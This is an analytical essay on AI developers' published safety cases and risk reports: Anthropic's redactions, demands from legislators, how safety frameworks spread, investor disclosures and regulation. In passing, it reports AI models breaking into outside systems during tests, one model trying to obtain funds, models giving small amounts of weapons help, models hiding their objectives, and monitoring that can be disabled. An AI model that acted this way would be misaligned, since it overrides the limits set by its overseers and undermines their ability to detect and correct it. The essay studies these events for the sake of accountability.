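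The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already announced a long-term inquiry in October, which began with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). On 27 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. According to Hamza Faisal's *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (2026), the company had a week to hand it over or explain each redaction.

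Anthropic refused on 4 December, the day of the deadline. In a letter to Byrne, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026) defended all the cuts on the single ground that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White, who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

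Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title. He accepted that Anthropic had a case for withholding the material from the public, but saw no reason why a parliamentary committee could not read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He also wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request is a better test of Anthropic's explanation than his first. Publishing the evidence would help rivals, but showing it to a committee would help them only if somebody leaked it. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, although it had already trusted METR's staff with the same material. If it refuses again, it will have to explain why it cannot trust the committee under similar conditions.

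Greg Casar, an American congressman, has had similar trouble getting full answers about the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office lists questions that the company failed to answer fully. Casar asks which models and what period the review covered, whether Anthropic can confirm that there were no other incidents, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. He also asks how one model tried to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding.

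Both politicians could ask precise questions because Anthropic had disclosed something or let METR do so, which is a real benefit of publication. But they were asking for cooperation, and by 4 December Byrne had been refused and Casar had received only partial answers. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR assessment and whatever else the company knows, which would turn a request into a legal demand.

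The Long-Term Benefit Trust is in a stronger position because it can require an external review of a risk report. As of August, it had not asked for one. Mowshowitz thinks it should request one for at least the next edition. Until it does, the public has to hope that an institution with the power to investigate further will do so.

### Which redactions fit a transparency motive

A developer that sincerely wants to be accountable will still redact some things. For example, Anthropic admits in the August report that its monitoring misses some of the work its models do and that there are simple ways to disable it. Readers need to know about these weaknesses to judge the risk, but they do not need instructions for exploiting them or details that would help someone build a weapon.

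Commercial secrets are more difficult because they sometimes include evidence that readers need. Removing a supplier's name doesn't change a reader's estimate of the risk, but if Anthropic removes its measurements of how fast research is going, the reader loses the grounds for believing its conclusion about research speed. The developer may still have good reason to withhold the measurements, but it then needs to express as much doubt in the public conclusion as the full evidence warrants.

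One way to judge a redaction is to ask whether reading the full text would change someone's view of the published conclusion. Most cuts to protect weapons information should pass this test. The "Not yet by a factor of 2" redaction fails, because readers of the private version learned that Anthropic itself was unsure. The redaction of an entire incident may also fail, if the incident was as informative about alignment as the review by Mythos 5 suggests.

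Only people who have seen both versions can apply this test. A published redaction policy would help everyone else. Anthropic has had the beginnings of one since its pilot report, in a rule that commercial sensitivity alone does not justify a cut, because the company must also weigh what the public would gain from the text. But Anthropic does the weighing itself, and in explaining the November cuts, it mentioned only the harm from publishing.

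A stricter policy would require the developer to give the reason for each cut, as Byrne's committee had asked, and to state whether the missing text supports the published conclusion or casts doubt on it. The developer could do this without revealing the text, and an outside reviewer could easily expose a false statement. Cuts made for commercial reasons could also have an expiry date, because details of how a laboratory worked in July become less useful to rivals as they catch up. A developer worried only about its competitors could accept such a date more easily than one that was hiding something embarrassing.

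METR already makes a statement of this kind in its publications. It began its report on four companies' internal AI agents by saying that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It could not write that about Anthropic in November, and said so at the top of the assessment. Anthropic's August report would have been more useful with a similar note beside the sentence on research speed, saying that the private version was less certain.

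## Can one developer's safety case set a standard for the others?

Other AI developers can act on a safety case more directly than the public can, because they can change how they train and guard their own models. Anthropic wanted its safety framework to serve as an example. If it wants its risk reports to do the same, they succeed as examples only when another company changes its practices after reading one.

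### How an example becomes a norm

Before anyone had published a safety case for a real AI model, a developer could plausibly say the task was impossible or premature. Publication weakens that excuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) argues that when one company commits to a measure, such as using outside auditors, others find it harder to call the measure impractical. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report also gave rivals an idea of how much work to expect.

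A published document also gives other companies a format. In the misalignment section of its August 2026 report, Anthropic describes the threat, lists the models it covers, defends its eight claims one at a time, assesses particular routes to catastrophe and explains how it might be wrong. For example, its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, or their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow. Another developer could use the same headings and supply its own evidence.

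If two companies published safety cases, outsiders could compare them claim by claim and ask why one had tested for something that the other had ignored. Even safety frameworks, which are much simpler documents, are difficult to compare. Pistillo (2025) reports in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that critics found the early frameworks too different to cross-check.

Once enough companies publish, the companies that haven't published stand out. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies, five of which had published safety frameworks. Of the four that had not, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F for that part of the index, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-minus. But a company without a public risk report doesn't stand out when only one of its rivals publishes them regularly. Embarrassment can push companies to adopt a practice that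 is already common, but a few companies have to adopt it for other reasons first.

Other developers would also have to agree on what to copy. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that companies should publish reports compiling the evidence about their risks, and that publishing only safety cases would be bad for public understanding. The worry is reasonable, because developers write safety cases to defend a conclusion. If every developer copied that form, readers could end up with a collection of one-sided arguments for safety.

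### What competitors can learn from each other

Rivals can't copy a safeguard unless they know how it works. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that they learn this mainly from public documents, because sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at AI companies tell her they read other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports to see how those companies handle practical problems, such as monitoring a model or training it to behave well.

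She complains that these documents rarely contain enough detail for engineers to reproduce a rival's method on their own systems, which they need to do to learn whether it works. She also thinks that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI, so a developer that copied the best available report would also copy its gaps.

OpenAI published a more useful kind of detail in August 2026, when it described new monitoring for its most capable models. The system checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing required, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another company can use those figures to estimate what similar monitoring would cost, but it would still need to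 know how to build the detectors and how often they miss worrying activity.

A developer that wants to set a standard therefore has to teach its competitors, even though this puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic defended its cuts in November by citing the fear of speeding up competitors. That fear is a serious reason to withhold measurements of research speed, but a much weaker reason to withhold a method for catching a misbehaving model, unless the method also makes models more useful.

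Cotra doubts that the field is ready for standards, because companies do not yet share an understanding of how large the risk is, what each is doing about it, or how well their efforts work. She would rather have outsiders investigate these questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, which is the work her employer, METR, does. She admits that this work has limits. When METR investigated how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

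### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best precedent for a voluntary document becoming common. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published one by December 2025. The other nine were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

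Some of this was plainly imitation. A footnote in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, along with guidance from METR, the British government and an industry body. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind (2026) treats such frameworks as an already established kind of document with "core components".

Governments deserve much of the credit for the later frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by a summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and four more companies joined afterwards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks that February, about 17 months after Anthropic. Anthropic's example probably helped the governments decide what to ask for, but it had not been enough to make these three companies publish.

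Developers have adopted the format of one another's frameworks more than the contents. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

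The gap was widest in governance. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, three other companies scored 25%, and the remaining eight scored zero. Governance should be the easiest area to copy, because a company can appoint a risk officer without knowing a rival's technical secrets. The missing detail Cotra describes can therefore explain only part of the failure to copy. The scores measure only what companies have written down, and some may have better arrangements than their frameworks describe.

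### Has anyone copied the risk report?

Anthropic's risk reports have not spread in the same way. In March 2026, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit, wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that no other frontier company gave a structured explanation of its decisions to go ahead with a model. They hoped that others would start, but Google DeepMind did not do so when it revised its framework in April. The centre's review of the new version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, lists the lack of "Anthropic-style Risk Reports" as a remaining gap.

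By early December, no other developer appeared to have published a regular risk report on all its models, though OpenAI had come closest. In its September post about Astra, OpenAI argued publicly that the safeguards on a dangerous model were adequate, but the post covers one model and mainly one kind of danger. Its November account of how it manages risk is broader, but OpenAI organised it by stage of development rather than around an estimate of the total risk.

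Anthropic's rivals have avoided publishing such an assessment, but probably not for lack of information. Williams and Freund note that the reports contain broadly what companies must already give regulators in California and the European Union. It may also be too early to judge whether rivals will follow, since Anthropic's first company-wide report is only ten months old.

Developers have adopted other practices in quicker succession. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff from METR access similar to an employee's, and a month later OpenAI announced assessors from four organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. The similar timing does not prove that OpenAI copied the idea, because companies with the same problems often reach similar solutions. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI introduced internal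 "Safeguards Reports" to guide its release decisions, a month before Anthropic published its first report on safeguards.

Companies can also copy each other's less useful ideas. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for regulators, separate from its main safety policy, and OpenAI did the same with its Frontier Governance Framework. Google DeepMind kept a single document. The centre's reviewer, who had argued that the split was unnecessary, welcomed that.

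### What the first company stands to gain

When Anthropic and OpenAI warned in September 2026 that their own systems could endanger humanity, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies had to gain. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), any company known for safety may attract customers, partners and staff more easily, have more influence over how governments design rules, and suffer less damage to its reputation after an accident.

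The company that writes the first risk report has a chance to define a good one by what it already does well. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection. If other developers modelled their reports on Anthropic's, they might also favour detection over prevention. A rival that had invested in preventing bad behaviour would then look worse than it was.

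A leader could go further and try to raise its rivals' costs. Economists have long recognized that a company can profit from an expensive requirement, even one it must meet itself, if the requirement costs its competitors more. A long risk report takes many months of staff time whether the developer has ten million customers or ten thousand, so it uses a larger share of a small company's resources. Monitoring that adds 20% to computing costs is more proportionate, because a smaller developer has a smaller computing bill. A standard built around monitoring would be hardest to meet for developers that let anyone download their models, since they cannot monitor how the models are used on other people's computers.

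There is little sign so far that one developer's safety case has set a standard for the others. No other developer has had to copy Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic alone has done the work and faced the embarrassing headlines. A plan to burden competitors this way would succeed only if a regulator or large customers later demanded the same from everyone. Anthropic's managers may have thought of that, but the company's conduct so far gives no particular reason to believe they did.

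There is better evidence that leading developers have set a low standard. Anthropic's reports rate its risks without setting a maximum acceptable level in advance, and all twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25% for saying how much risk they would tolerate. A standard modelled on current practice would let all of them continue to avoid saying this clearly. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than others although they differ little on the largest risks. But nobody yet knows how to measure those risks well, so an honest developer might also hesitate to name a limit.

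### Can standards also fall?

In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping language that implied the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic also moved some demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards for future models and could relax them if rivals did not keep up. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken any protections already in place.

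Critics of Anthropic's revised framework say that a public promise to pause had made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would provoke the same reaction. Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so the critics worry that these companies might treat the revision as permission to weaken their own promises without adding the risk reports that Anthropic offered in return. They also argue that if Anthropic believes it is impractical for any company to be careful alone, it should be campaigning harder for regulation.

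Williams and Freund nevertheless ended up more favourable than they began. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit what it would not do than to leave in place a promise it would break. They also valued the new reports, especially because these cover models used only inside the company. Anthropic had also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable, which could raise standards. Williams and Freund concluded that the overall effect would depend partly on how other companies reacted.

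One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers decided by July that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Much of that movement, however, came before February 2026, as the history collected by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues makes clear:

| Date | Developer | What its framework allowed |
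|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Lowering safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adopting its own protocols or not, depending on whether others adopt similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Lowering safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
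| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Lowering security if similar public models have less (the February wording is gone) |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Continuing development without the implied promise to pause |

If Anthropic did lower the standard for other developers, its October 2024 clause is a more likely cause than its 2026 revision. Within six months, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added similar clauses to their frameworks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival already had. But OpenAI attached conditions that Anthropic had not: it must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove it. All three companies faced the same competitive pressure, so the other two might have written such clauses without Anthropic's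 example.

Since February 2026, the clearest changes at other companies have been toward stronger commitments. In April, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for models that people could badly misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. It also added earlier thresholds that require it to respond to some dangers before they become severe. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because of its own experience with Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. Neither case shows that Anthropic's retreat did no harm, because other companies may have quietly dropped plans for stronger commitments.

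Clauses that refer to competitors could still lower standards later. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues describe how this could happen suddenly, if one careless company gives all the others grounds to relax their standards. It could also happen slowly, if each company accepts a small extra risk because it looks minor beside everyone else's, and nobody tracks the total. Williams and colleagues point out that companies usually know too little about a rival's safeguards to apply such clauses properly. A frank risk report would help rivals understand a company's safeguards, but they could also use the weaknesses it describes as an excuse to lower their own standards.

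### Evidence that a standard has raised practice

A standard improves practice only if at least one developer has to change to meet it. The strongest evidence that a developer's safety case had this effect would be a dated change at another company, such as a new safeguard or a postponed release, with staff accounts or documents showing that the safety case led to the decision. There is no record of such a change in response to Anthropic's risk reports.

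A change that follows the publication of a safety case is not enough to show that the document influenced it, because companies also learn from accidents. OpenAI made its new monitoring compulsory after the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's safety framework was more than two years old by then.

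Researchers could also repeat Stelling and colleagues' scoring every year. If the median rose from 18% towards 54%, companies would be catching up with the best of their peers, at least on paper. If the 54% rose too, the leaders would also be improving. It would be even more telling if a leader proposed a requirement it currently failed, since a company trying to make its existing practices the standard would have no reason to do that.

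Anthropic has promised to match better safeguards, and readers can test that promise without guessing at anyone's motives. OpenAI has described a monitoring system and said what it costs. If OpenAI also publishes how often the system catches misbehaviour, Anthropic can compare that rate with its own system's and, if OpenAI's is better, say in its next risk report whether it intends to match it.

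## Which stakeholders is a published safety case meant to reassure or inform?

A developer needs customers to keep paying and researchers to keep working. It also depends on its directors, investors, insurers and government buyers, and on journalists, who tell many of the others what a safety case contains. These readers make different decisions, so they need different things from it.

| Reader | Decision | What they need to learn | Would a private copy do? |
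|---|---|---|---|
| Board and trustees | Whether to let a release or a training plan go ahead | All the evidence, including disagreements among staff | Yes |
| Staff and recruits | Whether to join, stay or object | Whether the company behaves as it promised | For staff, but not for recruits |
| Business customers | Which tasks and systems to hand over to a model | How the model misbehaves in ordinary work, and what would stop it | Only for those large enough to negotiate |
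| Investors | Whether to buy shares, and at what price | How likely an accident is to cost the company money | Rarely, once the shares trade publicly |
| Insurers | Whether to offer cover, and at what premium | The likelihood and size of possible losses | Yes |
| Government buyers | Whether to buy, and for which uses | How reliable the model is in those uses | Yes |
| Press | What to report and what to lead with | New facts that they can quote | No |

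Most of these readers could work from a private copy, so a wish to reassure them barely explains why a developer publishes. Publication matters most to recruits, smaller customers, ordinary investors and the press.

### Readers who could ask for a private copy

Buhl and colleagues give a company's board as an example of a decision-maker that would receive a safety case. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the company filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A trustee alarmed by a risk report therefore has real power but could still be overruled. Publishing the report might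 help by letting outsiders raise the same concerns.

An insurer can demand information before it agrees to bear a risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers can make their clients more careful by charging riskier companies more, monitoring them, or refusing to cover those that ignore a safety standard. Insurers can also make matters worse by underpricing risk to win business or by encouraging clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but still doubts that the market will produce the right kind of insurer without government intervention. Ordinary policies usually exclude the catastrophes that risk reports are about, and Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover such a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).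 A developer might write a safety case to get cheaper insurance, but it is unclear whether any insurer has lowered a premium because of one.

Government buyers can ask for confidential evidence about how a model would perform in their own systems. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what the buyer could do with the models, so a more convincing safety case would not have settled it. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to permit every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company is still fighting that designation in court. A safety case might matter more in an ordinary purchase, but there is little evidence on whether agencies consult such documents.

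### Readers who depend on publication

Anthropic let its technical employees read its full pilot risk report. An applicant has only the public version and whatever current staff are willing to say. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* recounts that an Anthropic researcher resigned in the weeks before the share sale and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models remained low, as Anthropic had concluded in its August report. Someone who fears later systems could agree with that whole report and still resign or turn down a job. It is not known whether recruits read the reports before deciding.

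Business customers have to decide what a model may access. Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) uses the August report to advise companies to check permissions, monitoring and shutdown controls before using several autonomous agents at once. A blogger summarized the same report for security professionals in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Both suggest that someone thinks customers could use the information, though neither shows that a customer changed a purchase. The reports also fit this audience poorly, because Anthropic wrote them about catastrophes, while a business is more likely to worry about an agent deleting its database.

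Investors care about lesser accidents too. Rolfes, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, expects failures by AI agents to cost shareholders money through lawsuits, tighter regulation, security spending, slower adoption and lost trust among business customers. A risk report could help investors estimate some of those costs. A publicly traded company generally cannot give important information only to chosen investors, so private briefings can't replace a published report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covered the August report for investors on the day it came out, which shows that the news reached them but not that anyone traded because of it.

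Journalists are the clearest example of readers who use these documents. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) took its headline from Anthropic's February sabotage report, in which the company wrote that in some tests its models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes. A developer that publishes a frank report can't choose which part becomes the headline. The article also included Anthropic's view that the overall risk was low but not negligible, but people who read only the headline would have seen just the alarming part.

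### The 186 pages of August 2026

A safety case is legible if a reader can follow the reasoning without inside knowledge, and complete if it includes everything that bears on the conclusion. These aims conflict because every exception and incident a developer adds for completeness makes it harder to see which claims matter most. Removing them makes the argument easier to follow, but an expert may lose the detail that would have given grounds to disagree.

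Anthropic's August report leans towards completeness. Mowshowitz found almost all of its 186 pages "meaningfully new", so the company could not have shortened it much without losing information. But its length and structure affected what people took from it. The failure of the weapons filters was in Section 4, and The Next Web noticed that most other coverage led with something else. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains only one of the report's three kinds of threat, because Anthropic had set out the other two less formally. The security blogger counted four kinds, apparently by treating known and novel weapons separately. These readers were unusually patient, and a busy director or customer will probably read less.

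A longer document is not necessarily better argued either. METR reviewed the February edition in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It had access to non-public material as well as the text, and still thought Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

A short, confident summary will usually reassure people more than a long argument full of qualifications, even if it informs them less. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge an old criticism from other industries that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance, because good ones are so difficult to write and review. A developer can reduce the problem by putting the conclusion and the main reasons to doubt it on the first page, each claim and the evidence that would overturn it on the next few, and the detail after that. Customers and investors could then read only the opening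 pages, while specialists could read the whole document.

Dividing a safety case into layers of detail helps only if the first page still states the doubts. Anyone summarising Anthropic's public statement on research speed in August would have conveyed more confidence than the company privately had.

### What a developer could gain commercially

Morningstar's analyst called safety "central to" Anthropic's brand. A company with that reputation has a commercial reason to publish risk reports, which may help it win cautious customers and hire people who care about safety. It also has a reason to be accurate, since it would lose more than most companies if caught lying. A commercial motive is therefore compatible with an honest document, though less so with one that volunteers bad news nobody would otherwise have found, unless the company thinks candour will help its business.

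Safety might also make capital cheaper. If investors pay more for the shares of a careful company, it can raise the same amount by selling a smaller stake. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* presented the share sale as a test of whether the market rewards safety in this way. In November, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion and its shares rose on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But investors were also buying a very fast-growing business, so the share price does not show how much they paid for its caution.

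Published safety grades give some reason to doubt that investors gave safety cases much attention. SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* contrasts those cuts with a rise of more than $900 billion in the company's valuation. If the falling grade did not visibly put investors off, a good risk report is unlikely to have attracted many.

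A more cynical view is that warnings of danger are advertisements. A company that says its model could help somebody build a weapon is also saying that the model is very capable. AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Safety Warnings Land Differently* noted that Anthropic was publishing its warnings while reportedly considering a share sale at a valuation above $1 trillion. Parts of the August report could also serve as advertising, since disclosing the existence of Model 2 makes the company look good.

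The charge doesn't fit the rest of the report well. The gap in the weapons filters makes the company look careless and does nothing to recommend the product to customers. If the warnings were mainly for investors, the strongest version would probably appear in the document written for them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic instead played down the danger there and tried to sound like a normal company. Its safety views may also have hurt it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company told investors to expect extra scrutiny because of them.

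The charge is more plausible for warnings that contain no admission. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Amodei may well believe it, but the statement makes the technology sound powerful without making the company look bad.

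### What Anthropic told investors

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first describe the investment's risks. Before Anthropic's filing, Semafor wrote a mock risk disclosure for the company about the collapse of civilisation. Anthropic's actual disclosure was similar. According to Nolan, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern.

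Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the length at 69,800 words, more than four times that of Meta's equivalent. Several of the risks bear directly on the argument in Anthropic's risk reports:

- Models are getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
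- Models do a growing share of the safety research, and a misaligned one could undermine it.
- Capabilities may advance faster than the company can develop and test safeguards.
- Four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

In a prospectus, the company treats such events as threats to its business, warning, for example, that inadequate safeguards could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that this leaves out most of the risk to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. Anthropic's risk reports already give the public some of that information. They also rate how large each risk is,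 whereas companies' risk factors usually just list what "could" happen.

The legal consequences also differ. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement misstated something important or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, and they do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Investors can also sue over misleading statements elsewhere, which could include a risk report, but for fraud they must normally show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

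This puts Anthropic in a difficult position, which The State of AI described before the filing. If the company used the same language as its most worried employees, it would give hostile lawyers and senators a signed admission that its main product might be catastrophically dangerous. If it used much milder language, those lawyers could quote the employees, including a figure Hubinger had given.

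### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. Curi (2026) first reported this in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's reporting, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, and each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding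 AI safety probe*).

None of these accounts mentions risk reports by name, but a request for documents about safeguards could easily cover private versions and early drafts of them. Marketing materials would let the agency compare what a company tells customers with what it says internally. The demands are a way of gathering evidence and do not mean that either company broke the law.

Under consumer law, a company can be liable for deception over a claim it believes, if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A cautious lawyer might therefore worry about Anthropic's February rating of one weapons risk, which it had to correct in August. A legal case based on that rating would probably be weak, because few people consult a risk report when choosing a chatbot. A short claim such as "strongest safeguards", the phrase in City AM's headline,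 is more likely to influence a customer, and it lacks the report's qualifications.

### More truthful, vaguer or rarer?

Anthropic's statements about research speed give some support to the idea that legal exposure makes a company more truthful. The company was franker in its November filing than in its August report about how close it was to its threshold, and liability for omissions is a plausible reason. However, the models had improved by then, so the company may simply have been describing a new situation.

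There is also evidence of vagueness. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing, and only in the passive voice. Lawyers have good reason to prefer such sentences, because a statement that something could happen is almost impossible to prove false. A safety case is made of claims that can turn out to be wrong, such as that monitoring would probably catch a misbehaving model. If lawyers turned each of these claims into a warning, the document might be longer and more alarming, but it would no longer be an argument that anyone could test.

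Developers could also publish fewer of these documents, to give opponents fewer statements to use against them. A listed company gains less from staying silent, because it can also get into trouble for withholding information investors needed. OpenAI, which has been preparing its own share sale, will have to weigh the same risks. Anthropic has less freedom to stop publishing, since its policy requires a new risk report at least every six months.

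Anthropic's next report is due by about mid-February 2027 and will be its first as a listed company. Readers can compare it with the August edition to see whether Anthropic still rates each risk, numbers its claims about misalignment and admits mistakes that nobody outside the company had noticed.

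## Does publishing safety cases hold off regulation or help to write it?

Legislators who read a voluntary safety case might decide that companies are managing well enough without a law, or they might write the practice into one. A developer could publish much the same document hoping for either response. The laws and what each developer asked legislators to do are better evidence than the document.

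Lawyers also use "preemption" to mean a national law displacing state laws. "Federal override" is a clearer name for that, because it avoids confusion with companies pre-empting regulation by acting voluntarily.

### What developers must already publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, which they can do in a system card.

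New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of these duties. One difference, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), is that New York's regulator can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" on its own authority. It might therefore one day require something closer to a full risk report.

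In the European Union, most leading developers have signed a Code of Practice as a way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks, explaining why those risks are acceptable, what safety margins they have allowed, and which foreseeable conditions would undermine the justification. Such a report is close to a safety case as Buhl and colleagues define it, including the expiry condition.

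| Rules | In force | What the public gets | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | The framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, but serious incidents within 72 hours |
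| Code of Practice (EU) | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk | The full framework, and a report justifying the risks of each model |

None of these rules requires a developer to publish its full argument. Anthropic goes further by publishing its overall risk ratings and its reasons for carrying on. Regulators get much of this information anyway, so the voluntary part is mostly that everyone else can read it too.

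SB 53 also applies to voluntary documents, but only in part. It bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models anywhere, including in a risk report, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith. But the act's redaction rules apply only to documents that a company publishes to comply with it. In those, the company must describe what kind of text it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, so it may be free to redact a risk report with less explanation than the act requires for a compulsory document.

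### How voluntary action can stop a law

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett worked out the theory of pre-emption in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Citizens who want a law have to inform themselves, organise and lobby for it, all of which is expensive. In their theory, firms first decide how much to do voluntarily, and citizens then decide whether a campaign is still worth the trouble.

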